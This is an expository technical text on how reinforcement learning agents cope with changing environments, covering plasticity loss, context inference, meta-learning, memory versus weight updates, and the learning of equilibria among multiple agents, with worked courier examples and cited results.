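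The most direct way to check plasticity is to occasionally train a new network on the current task. If it overtakes the old one, the old one has lost plasticity. Runaway value estimates are easy to spot because the true values have an upper limit. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 100. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, helps to contain these estimates, but in Bordne and Biedenkapp's tests with noisy observations, resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation.

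| Sign | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Scores on earlier tasks fall | Protect the old weights; for a language model, train on its own current outputs |
| A new network learns the current task better | Periodic resets |
| More units output zero for every input in a sample of about 2,000 | Continual backpropagation |
| The average size of the weights keeps growing | L2 regularisation |
| The effective rank falls | Continual backpropagation, since L2 alone may not stop the fall |
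| Gradients shrink as the replay buffer fills | Draw recent records more often |
| Value estimates pass the highest possible return | Resets or layer normalisation |
| Rewards shift suddenly while the buffer holds mostly old records | Replay old records only where the change had little effect |

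## Recognising familiar conditions instead of relearning them

Relearning takes time even for a network that has kept all its plasticity, and it is often unnecessary. When the courier's bridge closes for the second time, the courier already knows what to do and only has to recognise that the bridge is closed.

An agent with a single set of estimates has to relearn a condition when it returns. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) moved the goal of a 9-by-9 grid back and forth between two corners every 300 episodes. Their Q-learning agent, which raises its exploration and step size when it detects a shift in rewards, took an average of 136 episodes to learn the second corner and 175 to relearn the first when the goal moved back. Ordinary Q-learning took 256 episodes after the first move and never caught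 up after the later ones. An agent with a separate table for each corner could switch tables instead of relearning, but it would need more storage.

### Change that is only missing information

An exercise by Sutton and Barto shows how much recognising familiar conditions can help an agent. A bandit has two arms. In case A, arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.1 and arm 2 gives 0.2. In case B, the averages are 0.9 and 0.8. Before every pull, one of the two cases is selected at random with equal probability.

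An agent that can't tell the cases apart can expect (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5 from arm 1 and (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 from arm 2, so it earns 0.5 on average however it chooses between them. If a coloured light shows which case applies, the agent can pull arm 2 in case A and arm 1 in case B, and earn (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 on average. Without the light, the agent can't gain the extra 0.05 by changing its step size or window, because the last reward carries no information about the next case.

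Suppose that each case lasts for many pulls, and that the payoffs are probabilities of winning 1. Past rewards then reveal the case. An agent that knows nothing about the two cases has to compare the arms directly, and needs about 100 pulls of each before the difference of 0.1 is twice its standard error. If the agent knows the two cases, a single pull of arm 1 is informative. A win makes case B nine times as likely as case A, so the agent should pull arm 1 again, for an expected reward of 0.82. A loss makes case A nine times as likely as case B, so it should switch to arm 2, for an expected reward of 0.26. The expected reward on the second pull is therefore 0.54 on average, which gives the agent four fifths of the benefit of having the light.

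### Turning a changing MDP into a fixed one

The same idea applies to any environment that switches between a set of MDPs. If we count the hidden context ξ, such as whether the bridge is open, as part of the state, the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a, ξ) never change. The context also follows fixed probabilities, such as a 1% chance each day that the bridge closes. The result is a single fixed MDP in which the agent sees s but not ξ, called a partially observable MDP. Adding the context to the state is more useful than adding the date, because a context can come back.

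The agent can't observe ξ, but it can keep a belief about it. For a context that stays the same, Run and Ding give the rule as

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) × Π p(s′, r | s, a, ξ),

where p(ξ) is how likely the context was at the start and the product runs over every step so far. A context gains probability when it predicted what happened better than the others did. The bandit calculation used this rule with one step, comparing 0.5 × 0.9 for case B with 0.5 × 0.1 for case A. If the context can change, the agent also has to move a little probability back to the other contexts at every step, which makes old evidence count for less.

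An agent can recognise conditions from transitions as well as from rewards. A van that slides further than usual when it brakes is probably on ice, and the driver can tell this before anything has gone wrong. *RoboAda* (2026) keeps explicit probabilities for several hypotheses about physical changes that a robot's policy can't observe. Most agents don't compute such probabilities explicitly, but any memory that makes the next action depend on past actions, rewards and transitions can have the same effect.

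The agent still has to explore, though, because memory can only use the evidence that the agent collects.

### Training an agent to adapt with fixed weights

In the bandit, the agent had to know the two cases beforehand. Meta-reinforcement learning gets this knowledge from practice in many different environments. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. Training repeats three steps:

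1. Draw an MDP at random from a large family.
2. Let the network act in it for several episodes. At each step its input includes the last action and reward, and its hidden state carries over from one episode to the next.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all these episodes, clear the hidden state, and draw another MDP.

Because the total reward covers every episode, exploring early helps if it improves later episodes. Once training ends, the weights can stay fixed, and all further learning takes place in the hidden state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed the same idea in parallel in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They describe it as using one reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network whose activity then carries out another.

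On new bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network in *RL²* earned an average total reward of 83.5. The Gittins index, which is provably optimal for a closely related problem, earned 82.8. On the hardest bandits, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate it, so the lower score was due to the slow outer training and not the network's memory.

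The MDP stayed the same between resets of the network's hidden state, so this training taught the network to identify its environment once after each reset. An agent that must notice changes while it is operating, such as a bridge closing, should also train on MDPs that change between resets.

### Robots that adapt in seconds

Rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, applied this approach to real robots. The controller trains in a simulator with randomly varied conditions, and on the real robot it infers the conditions from recent movements. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) point out in *LocoFormer* that such controllers suit one particular robot and use only a few hundred milliseconds of history.

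LocoFormer trains a single controller with PPO on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, some with two legs and some with four, with or without wheels. The controller uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds and isn't erased when the robot falls, so the controller can learn from a failed attempt.

When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds (a caption in the same paper gives tens of seconds) before it found that large thigh swings moved it along. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. Training had included no three-legged robots and none without lower legs. The paper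 gives no success rates for these demonstrations.

It does give simulation scores for ten existing robots that were not used in training. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate expert for each robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer with no practice | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but told the robot's dimensions | 0.78 |
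| Recurrent network with LocoFormer's training | 0.37 |

A long memory therefore helped more than an accurate description of the body. Recurrent networks don't always perform so poorly, however. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used one with only 2,084 weights to fly drones with four propellers. They first trained 1,000 policies by reinforcement learning, each for a different simulated drone. They then trained the small network to imitate all 1,000 without telling it which drone it was flying. It flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and adapted to each within milliseconds. With one drone on a fast figure-of-eight course, its average error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained specially for that drone.

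The network seems to infer the properties of the drone it is flying. A linear formula applied to its hidden state recovered a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, explaining 95% of the variation, though nobody had trained the network to estimate it. Training covered ratios up to 5. When the network flew a simulated drone with a ratio of 12, the drone stayed stable and followed the course, but its altitude was substantially wrong. Limiting the drone's ratio to 5 restored excellent tracking.

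### Adapting through the context window

A model can also adapt by reading a record of its past actions and their rewards. Run and Ding define in-context reinforcement learning as this kind of adaptation, with the model's weights fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on recorded data and then solved small, unfamiliar MDPs in far fewer episodes than Q-learning needed.

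With a language model, the record can be plain text that lists earlier attempts and their scores. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that using this simplest kind of record is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. If so, the model may copy the attempts in the record, even those that scored badly and that it should learn to avoid.

Copying is especially risky after a change. Run and Ding call an item in the record valid if the agent currently does better with it than without it, so an item's age and past success don't determine whether it is valid. After the bridge closes, yesterday's 20-minute trip by route A is misleading, even though it was recent and successful. It becomes useful again when the bridge reopens. An agent that keeps old trips therefore has to decide which ones are currently valid.

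### Whether memory is enough

Some experimental evidence now supports the view that stored notes can replace weight changes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen language models a store of written rules drawn from earlier episodes. Success rates rose as the store filled, but stayed flat for the same models without a store. Each model also beat its own baseline when it used the other model's store. The authors, who work for The Memory Company, say that feedback is enough for continual learning when a frozen model has such a memory. Their comparison with models that have no memory shows that memory helps, but it doesn't rule out further gains from changing the weights.

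*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that methods that only change the prompt are insufficient in most settings. It tested eight methods of adapting a language model with 8 billion weights to three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, company finance and biology. One method, which rewrites the prompt, improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost when the model moved on to biology. Only one method ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects. That method trains the weights but keeps the model close to its previous behaviour.

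That result is weaker evidence against using memory than it seems, because the prompt method kept only one prompt and overwrote it, much as the Q-learning agent overwrote its table when the goal moved. An agent that saved a prompt for each subject and recognised the subject might have kept its gains. The argument that the world is always bigger than the agent is harder to answer this way, because it implies that some conditions will match nothing the agent has saved.

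*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) takes a middle course. It freezes all the network's weights and adjusts only a short list of numbers, q, that represents the current conditions:

q ← q − α∇L(q).

Here L is the average squared error in predicting the results of recent actions, and ∇L(q) is the direction in which L rises fastest. The policy's weights never change, so the agent can't forget its skills. But it can adapt only to conditions that some value of q represents, and training determines which conditions those are.

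### Running the agent with its weights frozen

A builder can test these claims on a particular agent by making two copies, both with memory, and freezing the weights of one while the other keeps learning. The builder runs both under the kinds of change that occurred in training and under changes outside that range, then compares their recovery time and total reward. Recovery time is how long a copy takes to get back near the reward of an agent trained for the new conditions. Total reward accounts for whatever the learning copy loses while it relearns.

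Suppose the courier trained on roads where A takes 20 minutes with the bridge open and 50 with it closed, and B always takes 30. Both copies recognise a closed bridge after one slow trip and switch to B. The learning copy also updates its estimate for B with a step size of 0.1. Over the 100 trips after a change, they do as follows:

| Change | Weights frozen | Weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge closes (inside the training range) | Recovers after 1 trip; loses 20 minutes | Recovers after 1 trip; loses 20 minutes |
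| Bridge closes and B slows to 60 minutes (outside it) | Never recovers; loses 990 minutes | Recovers after 12 trips; loses 110 minutes |

In the second row, A is still the better route at 50 minutes, but the frozen copy has learnt to take B when the bridge is closed. If a frozen copy also fails inside its training range, the problem is in its training or its memory. Wiping a third copy's memory after every trip would show whether memory was helping at all.

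Supporters of broad training can fairly reply that this courier needed more varied practice. If B had sometimes been slow during training, the frozen copy could have gone back to A after one bad trip. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a builder can foresee, or generate at random, enough of the conditions the agent will meet. Training this broadly can take a lot of computing. LocoFormer, for example, took about 500 times as much as a controller for one robot.

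In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tested simulated robots largely in conditions outside their training range. The robots had trained with varied gravity, friction and mass, but never with broken parts. The researchers then locked a wheel of a rover, disabled three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters and bent a robot arm's screwdriver by 15 degrees. The frozen policies failed in all three cases. Within 60 minutes of operation, agents that kept learning from the true reward performed nearly as well as agents retrained from scratch.

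A robot in space may have no way to measure its reward, so another agent in the tests kept its old reward predictor and updated only its model of how the robot moves. It recovered quickly but less fully, and later got worse again.

A frozen policy failed here when a wheel locked, although LocoFormer had coped with a locked knee. The most likely reason is that LocoFormer had trained on a huge variety of bodies, while each of these agents had trained on only one. The robots and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

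In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared memory and weight changes in language models. They tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The memory held transcripts of earlier successes. The weight updates used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task.

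| | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Memory clearly helped more than weight updates did. Adding weight updates to memory raised the score by only 2.2 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two scores. However, the updates raised the average under all four ways of managing memory that the researchers tried. Another method of updating the weights gave mixed results, so the choice of method matters.

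With memory alone, the model made fewer lookups, which saved time, but it increasingly submitted database repairs without running a query to check them. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking, so changing the weights may be most useful for teaching a model how to use its memory. Each environment kept the same structure throughout, so the study measured how well a model learns a new environment, but not how it recovers when that environment changes.

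Tests of this kind need to run for a long time, because the learning copy may gradually lose plasticity and the frozen copy may fail once it has run for longer than it did in training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a frozen policy for a simulated car whose training histories covered about 20 episodes. Its return fell from 0.911 in episode 20 to 0.045 in episode 100, even though its memory never held more steps than in training. This decline isn't inevitable. RAPTOR's network trained on 5-second sequences and flew for several minutes at a time, until the battery ran out.

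## Why learning becomes unreliable when other agents learn too

So far the courier's roads have changed for outside reasons, such as a closed bridge or a market day. When rival couriers are learning too, the changes depend partly on what the courier itself does.

### A fixed game that looks like a changing MDP

A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents. In each state, all the agents choose actions at the same time, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all of their actions. A Markov game with only one agent is an ordinary MDP, and one with only one state is the same game played repeatedly, such as two couriers choosing routes every morning.

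No policy is best in itself, because its return depends on what the other agents do. The usual goal is therefore an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1964 result that discounted Markov games have an equilibrium in which each policy depends only on the present state. The result doesn't show how learning agents can reach such an equilibrium.

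An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If the others keep their policies fixed, this is exactly right. With one other agent, the learner faces the transition probabilities

p₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s),

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions a₂. Averaging the rewards in the same way completes an ordinary MDP. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that this MDP gives the learner the same probabilities of every sequence of states and actions as the real game, whatever policy the learner tries. Q-learning's convergence theorem therefore applies.

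Suppose route A takes 20 minutes if one courier uses it and 40 if two do, while route B always takes 30. If a rival takes A with probability q, A takes a courier 20 + 20q minutes on average. When the rival takes A on three mornings in ten, the average is 26 minutes, and the courier correctly learns to take A. If the rival then learns to take A on seven mornings in ten, the average rises to 34, and B becomes the better route. The rival's learning has changed the courier's MDP without changing the game. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's return can change even while its own policy stays fixed.

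Malenfant also bounds how fast this happens. In an episode with at most k moves, the probability of any outcome can shift by at most k times the total change in the rivals' policies. If each update changes a policy in proportion to the step size, what the agent has learnt about success is guaranteed to stay useful for a number of episodes inversely proportional to the rivals' step size.

### Why rivals are not like the weather

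Other learning agents may change their behaviour in response to what the agent has learnt, unlike ice, which forms on a route whether or not the courier prefers it. If the courier comes to prefer route A, a rival may leave it for that reason, and a robber may start waiting there. In a contest, such responses tend to remove whatever advantage the agent has just found.

Other agents' learning affects the earlier test of whether learning is worthwhile, which requires the time between changes, N, to exceed some multiple of the time the agent takes to relearn, L. When the changes come from the weather, the agent's builder can shorten L by using a larger step size, without changing N. If every courier uses the same learning rule, a larger step size shortens both L and N, because the rivals' policies also change faster. A smaller step size lengthens both.

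A road surface that breaks up under a heavy van also responds to the courier, but it follows fixed rules that the courier can include in its model. A rival's next move depends on the rival's own estimates, which the courier can't observe. The courier could treat these estimates as a hidden context and try to infer them. But if the rival is doing the same, the courier has to infer what the rival believes about the courier, and Lin and colleagues note that this reasoning can continue to any depth.

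### Two couriers who learn alike

With two couriers, the morning has four possible outcomes:

| | Second takes A | Second takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First takes A | 40 + 40 = 80 minutes | 20 + 30 = 50 minutes |
| First takes B | 30 + 20 = 50 minutes | 30 + 30 = 60 minutes |

One courier on each route is an equilibrium, because either courier would lose 10 minutes by joining the other on their route. This arrangement also gives the lowest total time, 50 minutes.

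Suppose both couriers are greedy, start with estimates of 20 minutes for A and 30 for B, and use a step size of 0.1. On the first morning both take A, and each needs 40 minutes. After seven such mornings each has an estimate of 30.4 for A, so on the eighth both switch to B and stay there. A is now empty, and either could save 10 minutes by going back, but neither has any evidence of this. Together they take 60 minutes every morning.

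A traffic report makes things worse. Suppose the couriers hear each evening how long A would have taken them, and use this to update their estimates. After their first morning on B they hear "20 minutes", and their estimates for A fall from 30.4 to 29.4. The next morning both go back to A, need 40 minutes, and raise their estimates to 30.5, so they return to B. They alternate forever, and their combined travel time averages 70 minutes. They keep choosing the same route because both draw the same conclusion from accurate, up-to-date information at the same time.

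The problem arises when both couriers switch routes at once. Let Φ be 60 when both take the same route, A or B, and 50 when they take different routes. Whenever one courier switches alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that courier's own time. If the couriers switch one at a time, and only to save time, Φ drops to 50 and they stop. If both switch from the same route at once, Φ stays at 60, so this reasoning no longer guarantees that they stop. A game that has a number like Φ is called a potential game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists potential games among the kinds of game in which simple learning rules converge.

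Couriers can also avoid moving together by choosing at random. If the rival takes A half the time, A averages 20 + 20 × 0.5 = 30 minutes, the same as B, so the courier has no reason to prefer either. Two couriers who both toss a coin are therefore in equilibrium. But they split up on only half of mornings, and their average total is (80 + 50 + 50 + 60)/4 = 60 minutes, compared with 50 when they split up, so an equilibrium can be a poor result for the group. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) warn in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that agents which each maximise their own reward may not produce an efficient collective outcome. Garrido-Merchán describes a road network in which a free new link makes equilibrium journeys a third longer, although the best possible total stays the same.

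Occasional random exploration helps the two couriers break their pattern. Eventually one tries A while the other is on B, finds that A takes 20 minutes, and keeps using it. In other games, though, steady exploration can lead agents to the wrong equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 3 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 1, while the partner still earns 3 from hares. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are both equilibria, but the stag pays each hunter more. Garrido-Merchán calculated what happens when the hunters take turns reconsidering and usually, but not always, pick the action that pays more against the partner's present choice. With a lot of randomness, both hunted the stag 26% of the time and both hunted hares 43% of the time. With very little randomness, both hunted hares 99.995% of the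 time. Hares are the safer choice when a partner sometimes makes mistakes, so both hunting hares is the most common outcome in the long run. More data or a larger network wouldn't change this, because the agents have learnt correctly from each other's mistakes.

### Going round in circles

The couriers both benefit from splitting up, but in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a courier carries valuables, and a robber picks a road to wait on. The robber wins 1 if they choose the same road, and the courier wins 1 if they don't. At equilibrium, each chooses either road with equal probability. If the courier favours road A, the robber learns to wait there, the courier learns to take road B, the robber follows, and so on.

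A simpler version with two numbers shows why small steps don't help. One agent controls x and earns xy, and the other controls y and earns −xy. The equilibrium is at zero for both. If each moves in the direction that raises its own reward, with step size α, then x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + αy)² + (y − αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore takes the agents further away. A smaller α slows the spiral but can't reverse it. Garrido-Merchán finds that with α = 0.1 and a start at x = y = 1, the distance grows from 1.4 to 3.8 in 200 steps.

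The monograph gives a similar result for rock-paper-scissors. Two agents start close to the equilibrium, where each plays all three actions equally often. They use multiplicative weights, a rule that raises the probability of actions that have earned high rewards, again with a step size of 0.1. Their distance from equilibrium is the sum of their KL divergences from the equal mixture, which is at most about 2.2. Over 2,000 steps, this distance rises from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first agent's probability of playing rock falls from 40% to 14%.

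The monograph describes the return as zero throughout. That can be only roughly true, since the starting policies already give the first agent −0.0125 per round, but the return does stay near zero when averaged over time. A smoothed graph of rewards would look flat, and someone watching it might well conclude that training had finished. Exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by learning the best reply to the agent's present policy, is a better measure because it rises as the agents spiral outwards.

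Average play comes much closer to equilibrium. In fictitious play, each agent plays the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. Garrido-Merchán ran it for 20,000 rounds on matching pennies, which has the same structure as the courier and the robber. By the end, each agent had chosen its first action 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of 50%. But each agent's choice in any single round was deterministic, so an opponent who knew it would have won every time.

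The explanation uses regret, meaning how much more the best single action would have earned over the whole run than the agent did, rather than dynamic regret. Suppose the courier averages v per morning and neither side's average regret is more than ε. Then no route would have earned the courier more than v + ε against the robber's average behaviour, and no road would have let the robber keep the courier's earnings below v − ε against the courier's average behaviour. If both adopted their averages, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching. With suitable step sizes, average regret under multiplicative weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so the averages approach an equilibrium.

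This helps a builder who trains an agent by self-play and then releases the averaged policy. It is of little help to a courier who learns on the job, because the robber faces the courier's current policy, not the average of the past year's policies.

### A limit on rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

A cleverer learning rule might be expected to stop the cycling in every game. In 2003, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule can do so if it meets these conditions:

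- Each agent's policy changes continuously, at a rate given by a fixed, smooth function of all the agents' current policies. There is no randomness and no memory of earlier play.
- The rate may depend on the agent's own payoffs but not on anyone else's. Hart and Mas-Colell call such rules uncoupled.
- The equilibrium is firmly stable, so small disturbances die away exponentially.
- The rule leads to equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

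Uncoupled agents may observe what the others do. Most independent learners are in a weaker position, since they observe only their own rewards.

The courier and robber example shows why these conditions conflict. Let x be the probability that the courier takes road A, and y the probability that the robber waits there. At equilibrium, y makes the courier indifferent between the roads, so the courier's payoffs determine y. Likewise, the robber's payoffs determine x.

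Now suppose it becomes slightly easier for the robber to hide on A. The equilibrium value of x changes, but that of y stays the same. The courier's rule must leave x unchanged at the new equilibrium. Since the rule doesn't depend on the robber's payoffs, it must also have left x unchanged at that value before hiding became easier, provided y was the same. So when x moves slightly away from equilibrium and y doesn't, the courier's rule does nothing to bring x back. The same holds for the robber's rule and y.

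The matrix that describes small disturbances has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, which exponential decay would require. The xy game has such a matrix, and its continuous version circles the equilibrium forever.

Garrido-Merchán describes the obstacle as one of information. Together the agents know enough to compute an equilibrium, but no agent does on its own.

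Learning rules can avoid the theorem's limit by using randomness and memory. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled rule that eventually settles on an equilibrium in any game that has one in which no agent chooses at random. Each agent remembers the last two rounds. If every agent took the same action in the second round as in the first, and the agent's own action was a best reply to the others', it repeats that action. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Remembering only one round isn't enough in general.

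Two couriers who follow this rule toss coins until they happen to split up the same way two mornings in a row, then keep those routes permanently. This takes ten mornings on average. The rule is closer to guessing and checking than to learning, and the wait grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each and only one equilibrium need about a million rounds.

When every equilibrium involves random choices, as with the robber, a learning rule that keeps a longer record of recent rounds can bring the long-run frequencies of the agents' choices close to equilibrium. To bring their current policies close as well, the rule needs a memory that can store things other than the last few rounds.

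### A less demanding target

The two couriers could also agree to use the date. On even days the first takes A and the second takes B, and on odd days they swap. Each then averages 25 minutes, and the total is always 50. The date coordinates the couriers without giving either of them any information about the roads.

This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no agent can gain by committing in advance to a single action instead. A courier who ignored the date and always took A would average 30 minutes, as would one who always took B, so both couriers do better to follow the plan.

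Even without a calendar, if every independent learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any repeated game with a single state. In the couriers' game, this guarantees that neither courier averages more than 30 minutes in the long run, since each could always take B. That rules out the case where the couriers alternated together and averaged 35 minutes each, but it doesn't guarantee the 25 minutes they get with the calendar.

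In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player could do better by always making one particular move, but a player might still gain by changing only some of its moves. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always match each other's throws, using each of the three equally often. Every round is a tie, and neither player could do better by always throwing the same thing. Yet a player who threw paper whenever it was about to throw rock would gain an average of a third of a point per round. An ordinary correlated equilibrium also rules out gains from such conditional changes. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often credit self-play with reaching this stronger kind of equilibrium, although ordinary low-regret learning guarantees only the coarse kind.

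### How hard it is in Markov games

In a game with several states, an agent that changes its policy also changes which states it visits. The regret comparison then depends on the transition probabilities and the other agents' changing policies, so the simple guarantee no longer follows.

Learning action values doesn't solve the problem either. A single agent can work out the best policy from the correct value of every action, but several agents may not be able to work out an equilibrium from theirs. Garrido-Merchán recounts that in 2005, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues constructed two Markov games with the same action values but different equilibria. Each game has only one equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state, so no method that uses only those values can find the equilibrium of both games.

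Theorists measure the difficulty of such problems with a class called PPAD. Its standard problem, End of a Line, involves an enormous set of points joined into lines. One program gives the next point on a line and another gives the previous one. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist, but the only obvious way to find one is to follow the line, which may have 2ᵐ points if each point is labelled with m bits. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve End of a Line quickly. Computing a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary kind in which agents choose independently, is PPAD-hard even for two players and a single state.

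Coarse correlated equilibria can also be hard to find in Markov games. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar summarise two results from 2023 in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026). Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard if it must use the same rule at every time step. Dylan Foster, Golowich and Sham Kakade proved a similar result for independent learners that all keep their regret low in games of fixed length.

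These results also limit how quickly agents can learn from unlimited experience. Anyone who knows a game can simulate agents learning it, so if a group of agents quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be a fast way to compute one. However, the results concern the worst case, and some games are easy, including the one the two couriers play.

A September 2026 paper by Yorulmaz and colleagues gives a method for independent learners that works in every discounted Markov game, provided each learner receives the exact value of all its actions after every episode. The agents share no policies, messages or random numbers. Each one adjusts its policy by small steps and uses the latest values as a forecast of the next. The steps are smaller for decisions early in the episode than for later ones, so the later decisions face a fairly steady mix of situations.

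For episodes of H steps, the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium shrinks as T^(−3/(3H+1)) over T episodes. Halving that distance takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when each episode has one step, and about 1,300 times as many when each has ten.

Discounting keeps this from getting worse without limit, because the agents can ignore rewards in the distant future. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps that matter grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n¹⁰, but slower than an exponential.

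That is progress in theory, but the guarantee requires far too many episodes to be practical. With γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a permitted error of 0.1 in the total, 51 steps matter, and the formula gives well over 10⁶⁶ episodes. The method does far better in small games. In the four tested, including one about road congestion, the error fell steadily over 1,000 episodes. A second version, in which each agent uses only its own experience, also made progress in all four games over 500,000 episodes, but its guarantee requires that the agents keep reaching every state often enough.

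Yorulmaz and colleagues also consider the task of producing a list in which each entry gives every agent a policy, and drawing an entry at random gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. If an assumption called "ETH for PPAD" holds, no polynomial-time method can do this to the accuracy they specify. This limit applies even to a central planner that knows the whole game, so better communication during learning wouldn't remove it.

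The proof embeds an ordinary two-player game in a long Markov game. If the list is short, a player who wants to deviate can watch the early rounds, work out which entry is in use, and play the best reply from then on. The list can rule out gains from this strategy only if it contains something close to a Nash equilibrium of the embedded game, which is hard to find. This argument need not apply to agents that also use shared random numbers throughout the episode. Polynomial-time methods exist for these agents, but their guarantee is weaker, covering only deviations based on the current state and time.

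### The assumptions after autumn 2026

ETH for PPAD states that End of a Line takes time close to 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the two programs. It is related to the exponential time hypothesis, which the new satisfiability algorithms refuted. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this refutation doesn't directly contradict ETH for PPAD. The new algorithms shrink the exponent by less than a factor of log n, and the original wording of ETH for PPAD already allows for such factors.

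Yorulmaz and colleagues leave out this allowance, and their stricter version is now false. A formula whose length is proportional to n can express the condition for being the end of a line, so the new satisfiability algorithms also solve End of a Line faster than that version allows. Their theorem still follows from the original wording, because it requires only that finding approximate Nash equilibria takes more than polynomial time, and small factors in the exponent don't affect that.

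Even so, the assumption is now more open to refutation, because by the same translation, an algorithm that solved satisfiability in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute even the original wording. Brunner and colleagues propose relying on an older conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis, under which no such algorithm exists. ETH for PPAD can hold only if that conjecture is true and End of a Line is nearly as hard as satisfiability in general.

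If it does hold, even very rough equilibria are hard to compute in some games. Deng and colleagues prove that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is some fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can always find policies that leave even 1% of the players unable to gain more than 0.99 by changing their own policy.

The second assumption, "PCP for PPAD", has held up better. It concerns networks of simple arithmetic gates, with loops allowed, in which each gate computes a number between 0 and 1 from at most two others. Numbers that satisfy every gate always exist. As *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it, the conjecture is that finding numbers that approximately satisfy the gates is PPAD-hard, even if some fixed fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture's original form. *Exploring the Tractability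 Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes that form as more demanding, because the translation from End of a Line must add very little to the problem's size. The fraction of gates allowed to fail has to be small, since *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives fractions above which some versions of the problem become easy.

In 2016, Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein studied large networks in which each agent has two actions and interacts with only three others. They showed that if the conjecture holds, finding policies that leave all but a small fraction of the agents nearly content is PPAD-hard. A proof of the conjecture would make that result unconditional, but it wouldn't prove that Markov games have no polynomial-time methods. PPAD-hardness shows that a problem is at least as hard as End of a Line, which is itself only assumed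 to be hard.

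## Training and testing agents among other learners

How best to train an agent among other learners depends mainly on whether the agents' interests are shared, opposed or mixed, and on whether the designer trains all the agents or only one. Two couriers who work for one firm and want to keep their total time down have shared interests. The courier and the robber have opposed interests. Two self-employed couriers have mixed interests, because both gain by splitting up but each would rather have route A. A firm that trains both couriers can choose their rewards and let them share information during training, while a self-employed courier controls only its own learning.

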